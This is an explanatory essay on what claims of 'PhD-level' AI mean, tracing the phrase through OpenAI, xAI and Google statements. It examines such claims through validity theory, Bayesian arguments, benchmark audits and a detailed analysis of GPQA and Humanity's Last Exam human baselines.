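# "PhD-level" AI: what expert ratings, benchmarks and practitioners' experience can show

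## What a "PhD-level" model is supposed to be

AI companies call their best models "PhD-level", and journalists have picked up the phrase. Calling a model PhD-level means claiming that it performs like someone who has a research doctorate or is earning one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did much to spread the phrase. One of its executives forecast "Ph.D. intelligence" in June 2024, and in August 2025 its chief executive told reporters that the company's newest model felt like "a PhD-level expert" in any topic. People have used the phrase for quite different abilities, from answering hard science questions to carrying out research, and evidence of one may not be evidence of another.

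### The degree

A PhD is the highest research degree that universities award, and it usually takes four years or more. Candidates first learn a narrow field thoroughly, and in many programmes they sit an oral exam on it. They then do their own research, write it up as a dissertation that must add new knowledge to the field, and defend it before a panel of experts. The panel judges the work rather than the candidate's intelligence, and nobody takes a doctorate in polymer chemistry as proof that its holder can do history, or even another branch of chemistry.

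People with first-hand experience of PhDs tend to play down cleverness. Matt Might's *3 qualities of successful Ph.D. students* lists perseverance, tenacity and cogency, and calls brilliance and quick thinking "neither sufficient nor necessary" in science. In Times Higher Education's *A PhD's 'grit' credential shouldn't be undervalued*, a former doctoral student says the dissertation took intelligence and "an equal measure of grit", and recalls going back to the library to make revisions just before the defence.

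A PhD is evidence that someone has command of a field, can work on one problem for years without much direction, and has finished a piece of original work that experts have accepted. In people these mostly go together, which makes the degree a useful shorthand, but an AI model might have one without the others.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

The systems called "PhD-level" are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their makers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and the group changes every few months. People have called OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 PhD-level. All three were frontier models at launch, and newer models have since overtaken them.

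In its simplest use, a model answers one message at a time. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. For example, according to Bucknell University's *Beyond Prompting* (2026), a workshop page for university staff, an agent can browse the web, run and debug code, manage files and combine such steps into a longer workflow. This difference matters a lot when comparing models with doctoral work, because a dissertation takes years rather than the minutes needed for an exam question.

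A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Two benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, recur in the history of the phrase "PhD-level". GPQA has difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote on subjects from the classics to quantum chemistry, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Comparing a model with people also requires a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people got on the same tasks under stated conditions.

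### How the phrase spread

In a talk at Dartmouth College's engineering school on 8 June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. She forecast "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years, according to Digital Trends' transcription. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* reports that when asked for a date, she answered, "A year and a half, let's say."

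Some coverage changed or dropped the limit to specific tasks. The engineering school's own account, Golec's (2024) *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, written two days after the talk, kept it. But the headline in The Decoder referred to fields instead of tasks, and a columnist in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), wrote that Murati had promised "PhD-level" intelligence "soon", with no limit at all. The columnist also asked what reaching that level means, and wished the moderator had asked this at the talk.

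OpenAI gave one answer that September, when it released o1, a model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. The company wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. It had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions in one part of the test, and o1 was the first model to outscore them. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". The phrase here means that o1 scored higher than a specific group of experts on a specific test. The results also show the claim's limits, since o1 got about 93% of the physics questions right but only about 65% of the chemistry questions.

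Within three weeks, journalists were using the phrase for something much more ambitious. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) placed GPT-4 at college or master's level and said "Ph.D.-level AI" was coming soon. This AI would generate new ideas, make strategic decisions and apply expertise across fields. A multiple-choice science test does not directly measure any of these abilities.

Elon Musk made the boldest version of the claim on 9 July 2025, in the livestream that launched Grok 4, a model from his company xAI. According to Axios's *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), the claim grew within minutes. Musk first said Grok 4 was smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously, then "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", then "better than Ph.D. level". His fullest sentence, quoted in PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy*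 (2025), said that "With respect to academic questions" the model was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". He then conceded that it might at times lack common sense and that it had not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics, which he said was "just a matter of time". A month later, the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quoted the claim as "better than PhD level in everything", without the limit to academic questions.

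Musk and the xAI team also cited exams as evidence. Musk said that Grok 4 could get perfect scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and near-perfect scores on the GRE, its counterpart for graduate school. According to Scientific American, xAI reported that the model scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam unaided, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% in a "Heavy" version in which several agents work on a problem together. The exam covers over 100 disciplines, and a person with one doctorate could hardly answer questions in most of them, so 44% may be well above what any individual would get. But the score doesn't show whether the model beats a chemist at chemistry. Supporting the claim that it is better than PhD level in "every subject, no exceptions" would require comparing it with specialists in each subject.

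Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took up the phrase for GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. In a briefing that the BBC reported, he said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 was the first that "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic". At the launch, the description became "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" (Tangermann, *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*) and "a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket" (Fox Business, *OpenAI GPT‑5 is here*). All of these comparisons describe what it is like to talk to the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also uses the phrase in a passage on tone, which says that with less flattery and fewer emojis, using GPT-5 should feel like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence".

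The same announcement includes a measurement closer to expert work. On an internal benchmark of knowledge work from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering, GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". The experts did better in the other half, so GPT-5 did well for a chatbot but fell well short of being a legitimate expert in every field.

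Murati and Altman, two executives at the same company, gave the same models different school grades fourteen months apart. Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, while Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. Nobody had measured these grades, and "PhD" entered the language of AI as the next grade up.

### Replies and rival definitions

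Some critics questioned the companies' motives. Carissa Véliz, of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, told the BBC that AI companies had not managed to make their systems really profitable and feared that the bubble might burst if the hype stopped, so the talk of PhDs might be "mostly marketing". The technology site Ars Technica had already called such claims "generally specious marketing talk". A sales motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

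At a conference in September 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense. Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"* quotes him as saying that current systems "have some capabilities that are PhD-level", but that a general intelligence would be "performing across the board at the PhD level". His main evidence, as Tangermann reports it, was that chatbots can make mistakes in high school maths and simple counting if a user poses a question in a certain way. He also said they can't keep learning after training and lack great scientists' ability to spot a pattern in one subject and apply it in another. He said fixing these problems would take five to ten years and "probably one or two missing breakthroughs".

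Hassabis runs a competitor of OpenAI, and Tangermann adds that Google's own Gemini 2.5 made things up too. Although Hassabis used the word "nonsense", he granted that the models have "some capabilities that are PhD-level", which is close to what Murati had forecast and what OpenAI had written about o1. The disagreement is over whether having some PhD-level capabilities makes the whole system PhD-level. Counting errors are evidence against that inference, because a person with a doctorate in mathematics does not miscount when someone rewords the question, but they do not invalidate a high score on graduate physics.

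Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, tried to give the phrase a testable meaning in a blog post, *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025). Fortnow set aside knowledge, which anyone can look up, and proposed the "ability to understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field." Many doctoral programmes already test this ability by giving candidates a list of research papers in advance and then questioning them about the papers in person.

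Fortnow gave GPT-5 a small version of this exam, using two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper shows that the algorithm is optimal and the other shows that it is not, so a candidate who understood both should be able to explain how both can be right. Fortnow found the answers more technical than one would like, but judged that the model would likely have passed. Fortnow added that a good student might work harder to understand the paper intuitively and might later extend it.

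This is one examiner's impression from one pair of papers, and a reader commented on the post that the newer paper cites the older one, which makes the puzzle easier. Another reader raised a more basic objection, that oral exams work on people because people cannot remember a lot of material without understanding it. A model may be able to, in which case a pass would be weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student.

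Fortnow noted that a PhD takes significant original research as well as passing the oral. As of September 2025, Fortnow had had no luck getting any language model to make real progress on an open question. On this view, such models might have "PhD-level expertise" and still be unable to replace the students who do the research. One commenter attributed the gap to GPT-5's inability to stay with a single problem for months, though in a half-hour conversation it seemed as insightful as any good PhD student.

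Others doubt that the degree marks a level of intelligence. Replying to Musk, Greenhalgh (2025) argued on a personal blog that a PhD shows, or should show, a commitment to the process of producing knowledge, and should not serve as a benchmark for content knowledge. The biologist Claus Wilke, in a passage that FlowingData reproduces, wrote that a doctorate takes tenacity rather than exceptional intelligence, and that a model presumably has tenacity for as long as somebody pays for the computing. In his view, AI lacks the ability to reason and self-reflect, an accurate mental model of the research topic that develops over time, and above all the ability to handle facts that few people have met or written about, which doctoral research requires because it happens at the edge of human knowledge.

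Whether a model "actually" reasons or introspects is hard to observe from outside, and Wilke's opponents could argue about it indefinitely. The point about the edge of knowledge is more useful, because one can check it: give a model a problem whose answer nobody has written down, and see what comes back. It also explains why exam results and research results may come apart. An exam needs an answer key, so somebody must already know the answers. (FlowingData doubts that customers want the real thing anyway. Ask a PhD assistant a question and you get more questions, followed five to seven years later by an uncertain answer. Most people want a diligent intern.)

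### Four readings

Speakers on both sides have thus been using one phrase for at least four claims.

1. The model answers the questions that a PhD holder can answer. This exam reading is what OpenAI meant with o1, and what Musk's sentence about "academic questions" comes to, although Musk stretched it over every subject. Fortnow's definition belongs here too, in a stiffer form, because the questions concern recent research and the examiner can follow up.

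2. The model produces work of the same quality as an expert's on set tasks, such as a legal memo, a data analysis or a piece of code. Murati's "specific tasks" fits this set-work reading best, though Murati named no task. OpenAI's internal benchmark for GPT-5 measures it, for professionals in general rather than for people with doctorates.

3. The model carries out research independently: it finds a question worth asking, works on it for as long as it takes, and arrives at something new that experts accept. Greenhalgh and Wilke hold that a doctorate stands for this research reading, and Fortnow treats it as the part of the degree that lies beyond expertise. The journalists at Axios had something like it in mind in 2024. Musk expressly did not claim it for Grok 4.

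4. The model does such things reliably, across a whole field or across all fields. Hassabis makes this breadth reading the standard for general intelligence. Altman's "expert in anything" asserts the breadth, and leaves the kind of work open.

A person who has done original research in a field can usually also answer exam questions about it and do competent routine work. A model that can do one of these may not be able to do the others. The breadth reading is also odd because no human meets it across all fields, so a model could fall short of Hassabis's standard and still know more subjects than any living PhD holder. People with doctorates are reliable within their own field, though, and the complaint about counting errors is that models lack this reliability.

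### From "PhD-level" to the "AGI era"

By autumn 2026 OpenAI had moved on from "PhD-level" to "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its executives suggested that AGI might have arrived, Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. AGI usually means an AI that matches the full range of human abilities, but definitions vary widely. OpenAI's partnership agreement with Microsoft once tied the term to a system that could generate up to $100 billion in profit, according to Windows Central.

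Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to another outlet's report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he also suggested people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

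This fully matches the breadth reading, by the definition Hassabis had given a year earlier. It is also harder to check than the older phrase, because a spiritual concept has no comparison group. Anyone who doubts that a model is PhD-level in chemistry can give chemists the same questions, as OpenAI did for o1.

Responses came quickly. Siegler thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, which Siegler believed it had become, and saw no downside for OpenAI in doing so. Australian specialists rejected the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Live Science reported warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators, who argued that Astra's record scores owed much to heavy prompt optimisation, which means tuning the instructions until the model does well on the test. They also argued that opaque testing made it hard to tell how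 reliable the model was in ordinary use.

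## How a test result is turned into a claim about competence

A high score on a science test is direct evidence only that an AI system is "PhD-level" at exams. Treating the score as evidence of professional or research ability also assumes that such ability goes with exam success. Specialists in educational testing have spent decades developing methods to state and check such assumptions, and researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI benchmarks.

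### Construct validity

Psychologists call qualities such as intelligence, reading comprehension and skill in chemistry constructs. Unlike height, constructs can't be measured directly, so psychologists estimate them from behaviour, such as answers to questions. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a benchmark for "intelligence" lacks construct validity, a high score on it may be irrelevant or even misleading.

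Several kinds of evidence help show whether a test score reflects competence. A chemistry test should cover the important parts of chemistry (content validity), and its scores should predict how well people later do in the laboratory (predictive validity). The scores should also correlate with scores on other chemistry tests (convergent validity), and more strongly than with scores on tests of other subjects, such as history (discriminant validity).

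A benchmark's name is not evidence that a high-scoring model has the ability it names. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who makes the point that beating humans on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at the ability itself. WinoGrande, for example, is supposed to test common sense, but a model only has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to.

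### From a score to a claim

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Michael Kane, 1990) argues that validity is a property of an interpretation of test scores rather than of the test. Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to decide which students are ready for calculus. The test may measure algebra well but predict poorly who will cope with calculus, perhaps because the calculus teacher covers the necessary algebra. The college reasons from score to placement through a chain of inferences, and Kane calls such an argument "no stronger than its weakest links".

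*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications (how someone uses the result). These apply to an imagined claim such as "The model scored 90% on doctoral chemistry questions, so it is a PhD-level chemist."

Scoring turns the model's answers into a number. Mistakes in the answer key would distort the 90%, and a bad marking rule could too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives an example from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that lets a model make five guesses per picture. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full marks if it guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, but none if it lists two other kinds of schnauzer and misses the right one. Marking only the final answer can also hide bad reasoning.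 Ananya reports that when researchers had GPT-4 and older models multiply numbers step by step, they found some correct answers with completely wrong working.

Generalisation is the step from these questions to others like them. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it is safe if the model is independent of the test questions (which contamination would prevent), the questions are a random sample of the relevant kind, and there are enough of them. With 200 questions, a score of 90% would have a 95% range of roughly 86% to 94% from the random choice of questions alone. An unrepresentative sample can cause a larger error. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics contest that uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy because calculators are banned. Success on it would not predict how a model does with larger numbers. Similarly, a chemistry test made up of questions with one tidy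 answer can't represent the rest of chemistry.

Extrapolation is the inference from how well a model answers test questions to how well it would do the work. A chemist's work includes deciding which reaction is worth trying, working out why the yield is low, and noticing when a dirty sample has made a measurement meaningless. According to Kane, the inference depends on how far the test and the work draw on the same processes. The direct check would be to give a range of models both the test and real laboratory problems, and see whether the models with higher test scores do better on the laboratory problems.

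Finally, using the result to call a model "PhD-level" implies a cut-off, and a score of 90% can't be judged against that cut-off until chemists have answered the same questions. The model has beaten them on this test if they average 70%, but not if they average 97%. Whether a score is good enough also depends on the stakes, because a student who wants a reaction mechanism explained can tolerate more errors than a company that lets the model plan experiments unsupervised.

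Good evidence for every step in the argument may still not support the conclusion, because the steps may rest on tests of different setups. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a case in legal research where a benchmark and a study of the system in use can each be sound without supporting a combined conclusion. In chemistry, the benchmark might test a model on its own, while a laboratory study tests the model with search tools and a chemist checking its output. The company could not learn from either one how the model would perform with search tools but without the chemist.

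The imagined claim is weakest at the extrapolation step. The score alone is little evidence that the model is a good chemist, though nobody has shown that it is a bad one. When a step lacks support, Kane recommends collecting the evidence or narrowing the claim. A narrower claim might be that the model answers doctoral chemistry questions at least as well as a specified group of chemists, which is the kind of claim OpenAI made for o1.

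### When a person and a model get the same score

People similarly infer competence from exam results all the time, often reasonably. Someone who passes a hard doctoral exam in chemistry has usually spent years in lectures and laboratories, which also help to build research skill. In people, the exam can therefore indicate research skill without testing it directly. The link is imperfect, since some people excel at exams but have no research ideas of their own.

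A model may have learned from more textbooks and worked solutions than any person could read, without ever having had an experiment fail. Kane notes that interpreting a score in the usual way assumes that the examinee comes from the appropriate population. A test with spoken instructions, for instance, may be a poor measure of the ability of someone who can't hear them. Examiners developed their interpretation of doctoral exams for people, so applying it to models requires new evidence.

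A model can pass a test in a way the test's designers didn't intend. The Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test that WinoGrande later replaced, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences that were meant to require common sense, such as one in which a tree falls through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. RoBERTa, an early language model, scored over 80% in some cases. Researchers then altered the sentences so that they made no sense and a person could not be expected to answer. According to Ananya, RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, where guessing would give 50%. It was apparently using which words tend to occur together, such as "roof" and "repaired". Current models are far more capable than RoBERTa, but test designers still can't assume that these models answer in the intended way.

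Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose that before an exam a candidate is equally likely to be a competent researcher or not, and that competent people pass 80% of the time and incompetent people 5% of the time. Then:

P(competent | pass) = (0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 0.94

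In a group of 200 candidates, 80 of the 100 competent ones pass and only 5 of the others do, so 80 of the 85 passes belong to competent people. Now suppose the candidate is a model, and that a model without research competence would still pass 70% of the time:

P(competent | pass) = (0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.53

Passing the same exam raises confidence in the person's competence from 50% to 94%, but in the model's only to 53%. Failing is also less informative for the model, lowering confidence to 40%, compared with 17% for the person.

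A harder exam makes a pass stronger evidence of competence only if it lowers the pass rate of incompetent models by a larger proportion than that of competent ones. If half of the models are competent, and a harder exam cuts the pass rate to 40% for competent models and 35% for incompetent ones, a model that passes still has a 53% chance of being competent, because only the ratio between the two rates matters.

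Much of the disagreement over "PhD-level" is in effect about how often a model without research competence would pass. Someone who thinks such a model would pass only 10% of the time should be 89% confident, after a pass, that the model has research competence. Researchers could partly settle the disagreement by counting how many models that do badly at research tasks pass the exams.

### What audits of benchmarks have found

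Benchmark designers often skip validation. Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which makes it hard to extrapolate from their results to real work.

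These figures depend a good deal on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its findings may not apply to the tests companies cite in their announcements.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, put benchmark scores through Kane's four steps. To estimate how fast AI is getting cheaper at a given level of quality, Zhu combined 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks into one capability scale, and then audited the scale:

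| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Failed | On six of the nine older benchmarks that Zhu could test, models of equal estimated capability scored differently depending on their release year, which is consistent with contamination |
| Generalisation | Not established | Too few models had taken the same tests |
| Extrapolation | Passed | The scale rose with release date and agreed with other rankings, including one based on users' preferences |
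| Use | Passed | Estimates were most precise for the most capable models, the opposite of what Zhu had expected |

Zhu calls the pass for extrapolation the least informative of the four results, because almost any reasonable measure of capability would have passed. None of the checks compared the scale with the quality of real work.

Zhu then removed the six suspect benchmarks and rebuilt the scale. The models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them changed. Under two of three statistical treatments, the estimated effect of capability on price roughly halved. Zhu concludes, "Agreement on rankings therefore does not license claims about levels or increments."

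Image recognition shows a similar pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. Benchmarks may therefore be quite good for telling which of two models is better but unreliable for telling how good either one is, which is what a claim of "PhD-level" ability is about.

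### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. This is the best reply to the worries above, because merely memorising chemistry answers would not make a model good at logic puzzles. Psychologists have long used the same pattern in people to argue for general intelligence.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes earlier studies which found that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. A single factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

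Kearns, who also worked on the Oxford review, suspected that this factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on most tests, so size alone could make scores rise together. The thesis uses results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, spotting fallacies and keeping track of shuffled objects. The usual statistical model for such data is

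x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L records how strongly each ability affects each score, and e is error. Kearns added size as an influence on the hidden abilities, and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%.

The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size. In the usual model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. In Kearns's version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns also hid each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it from the other tasks. The new method had a lower average error than an existing one and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

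The results don't fully support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, and size explained slightly less than half of the variation in the dominant factor. A version with rescaled scores but without size also produced three large factors, of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Even if the factor matched size perfectly, it could still be an ability, since larger models may be more able.

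The general factor makes it unlikely that high scores come only from a few leaked tests or from tricks that work on one benchmark, and it supports generalisation from one set of exam questions to another. It gives much less support for extrapolation beyond such questions. Factor analysis can only find what the tests have in common, and if they all consist of short questions with known answers, this may include a skill at answering that kind of question. A strong general factor also makes it harder to single out ability in chemistry, because chemistry scores may then be no more closely related to each other than to history scores.

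Adding more exams of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. With the invented pass rates above, passing ten exams would raise confidence in the model's research competence from 50% to 79%, but only if an incompetent model's results on the exams were independent of each other. If the same exam-taking skill explained all ten passes, they would provide little more evidence than one. The more strongly exam scores are correlated among models that can't do research, the less evidence each new exam adds.

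Tests of actual work would add more, but they have covered few models. Of the 64 benchmarks behind Zhu's scale, only two were built specifically to measure economically valuable work. One had results for eleven of the 782 models and the other for twelve.

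## Exam-style benchmarks and the experts they are compared with

Much of the evidence for calling models "PhD-level" comes from exams in which a model and some experts answer the same questions, and the higher score counts as the better performance. The result also depends on which experts took part, how hard they tried and whether the answer key is correct. GPQA, the test that OpenAI used for o1, shows how much these details matter because it documents its human testing unusually well.

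### How GPQA works

Researchers at New York University and elsewhere released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in late 2023. They wanted questions that a clever person could not answer just by searching the web, so they hired people who had or were working towards PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry to write four-option multiple-choice questions.

Another expert in the same field then tried to answer each question and commented on it, and the writer could revise it. A second expert answered the revised version. Finally, three people with similar training in other fields tried to answer it, so a physicist might face a chemistry question. These non-experts could use the web and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. The team paid contributors almost $100 an hour on average and offered large bonuses for correct answers, so most of them probably made an effort.

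The experts, working in their own fields, agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. The figure may not be higher partly because a field like chemistry is so broad that a polymer chemist may know little about enzymes. From the experts' comments, the team found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had recognised making a mistake. Counting those questions as sound, along with the ones where the expert agreed with the key, gives 65% + (0.25 × 35%), or about 74%. The other 26% is probably a mixture of bad questions and good questions that experts got wrong without realising it. The non-experts scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

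These results are good evidence that the questions require specialist training, and that half an hour of searching is a poor substitute for it. Reasoning clearly helps too, although the newsletter From the New World argues that the need for specialist training makes GPQA a test of narrow expertise, and that companies are wrong to present it as a test of reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of intermediate steps, scored 51% on GPQA's hardest questions, while o1 scored 77%. Greater knowledge of science is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

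Those hardest questions are the Diamond subset, which almost everyone now uses. It contains 198 of the 546 questions the team collected. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard page from the model-testing company Vals AI, a question qualified if the experts answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. The team also included questions that one expert got wrong through a clear mistake.

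The original experts scored about 81% on Diamond, but they are a poor baseline because their own correct answers were used to select its questions. A fair baseline needs new experts, and OpenAI recruited some for its o1 comparison.

| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original experts | All 546 | 65% |
| Original experts, not counting mistakes they recognised | All 546 | 74% |
| Skilled non-experts with web access | All 546 | 34% |
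| Original experts | Diamond (198) | About 81%, inflated by the selection |
| New experts with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI | Diamond (198) | 69.7% |

People often mix these numbers up. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, gives the 65% and 34% as scores on the 198 Diamond questions, although they come from the full set. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a page about the institute's own version of the test, credits the 69.7% to the GPQA paper instead of to OpenAI. The differences are large enough to change whether a model outscores the experts. In 2024, o1's 78% was above the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's experts but below the 81%.

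### Did o1 really beat the experts?

With only 198 questions, luck matters. If they are a random sample of questions of this kind, a score of p on n questions has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This comes to 2.9 percentage points for o1's 78% and 3.3 points for the experts' 69.7%. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.9² + 3.3²), or 4.4 points. o1's lead of 8.3 points is 1.9 times this standard error, just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require for statistical significance.

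However, o1 and the experts answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for everyone. A paired analysis can take advantage of this by looking at the questions that only one side got right. If b is the share that only o1 got right, and c is the share that only the experts got right, then

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

The lead, b − c, is fixed at 8.3 points, so the fewer questions that only one side got right, the smaller the error. If the two sides' answers were independent, there would be about 77 such questions. The lead is statistically significant if there were 71 or fewer, which seems quite likely. So o1 probably did beat this group of experts on this type of question, but we would need the experts' individual answers to confirm it.

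The calculation accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not of experts. A different group might have scored 65% or 80%, especially if they were paid differently, because someone on a flat fee has less reason to spend half an hour on one question. OpenAI's announcement does not mention how many experts took part, what they were paid or how long they had.

OpenAI also tested o1 under favourable conditions. It used the setting that lets the model compute for longest, and the 78% comes from a majority vote over 64 attempts at each question (single attempts averaged 77.3%). When Vals AI ran o1, the model scored 73.2%, 3.5 points above the experts and well within the margin of error.

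The average also hides large differences between subjects. o1 scored 93% in physics, which accounts for much of its overall lead. Its 65% in chemistry was below the experts' average for all subjects, so it may not have beaten the chemists. It scored 69% in biology, but Diamond has only 19 biology questions, compared with 86 in physics and 93 in chemistry. The standard error of the biology score is therefore about 11 points, which is too large to show whether o1 was better than the biologists.

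### What happened to GPQA after o1

These doubts now matter mainly for the history of the phrase, because the best models now answer these questions better than the experts, whichever baseline is used. On Vals AI's leaderboard of 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Gemini's score is about 26 points, or seven standard errors, above that of OpenAI's experts, and 14 points above the inflated 81%.

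GPQA is therefore saturated, meaning that the top models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Twenty-six models on the leaderboard score above 90%, and first and tenth place are fewer than five questions apart. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. A newer model might know much more chemistry than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its GPQA score could hardly show it.

The result is still impressive despite saturation. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, said in one of the group's podcasts that GPQA had lasted well, since models only saturated it in the winter of 2025, two years after its creation. He argued that even a saturated benchmark is useful, because people can learn something definite from it about what models can do.

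A model's score still depends heavily on how people run the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 86.6% in Vals AI's runs, far above OpenAI's experts, but only 65.2% in the UK AI Security Institute's, which is below them. The scores probably differ because of how much the model reasoned before answering. The institute's run of GPT-5.1 took about two minutes for the whole test, while its run of Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and gave 92.9%, close to Vals AI's 91.7% for that model.

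Smaller choices about how a test is run also affect scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's score on Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research behind that article, attributes the largest errors to bugs and instability in the services testers use to access the models.

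There is little sign that companies use this freedom to inflate their GPQA scores. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared each published score with its own measurement. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 points. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

As models approached top scores on older tests, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI set out to build a harder one. They offered a $500,000 prize pool for questions, which experts around the world submitted. Most questions need a short written answer, and some are multiple-choice. Each has a single answer that a computer can check.

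The organisers first gave each submitted question to several frontier models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter, and human reviewers then cut these to the final 2,500. When the exam came out in January 2025, even the best models scored below 10%.

Models were bound to score low at first because the organisers had thrown out the questions that models could answer. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would fail on a typical expert question. The later rise is more informative. xAI reported 25.4% for Grok 4 without tools in July 2025, and Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Both figures are old, since several generations of models have come out since then.

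Humanity's Last Exam has no human baseline. Nobody has given specialists the questions in their own subjects under fixed conditions and published the result. Although the exam's questions are generally harder than GPQA's, it therefore can't support a claim to have beaten a group of PhD holders, whereas GPQA can.

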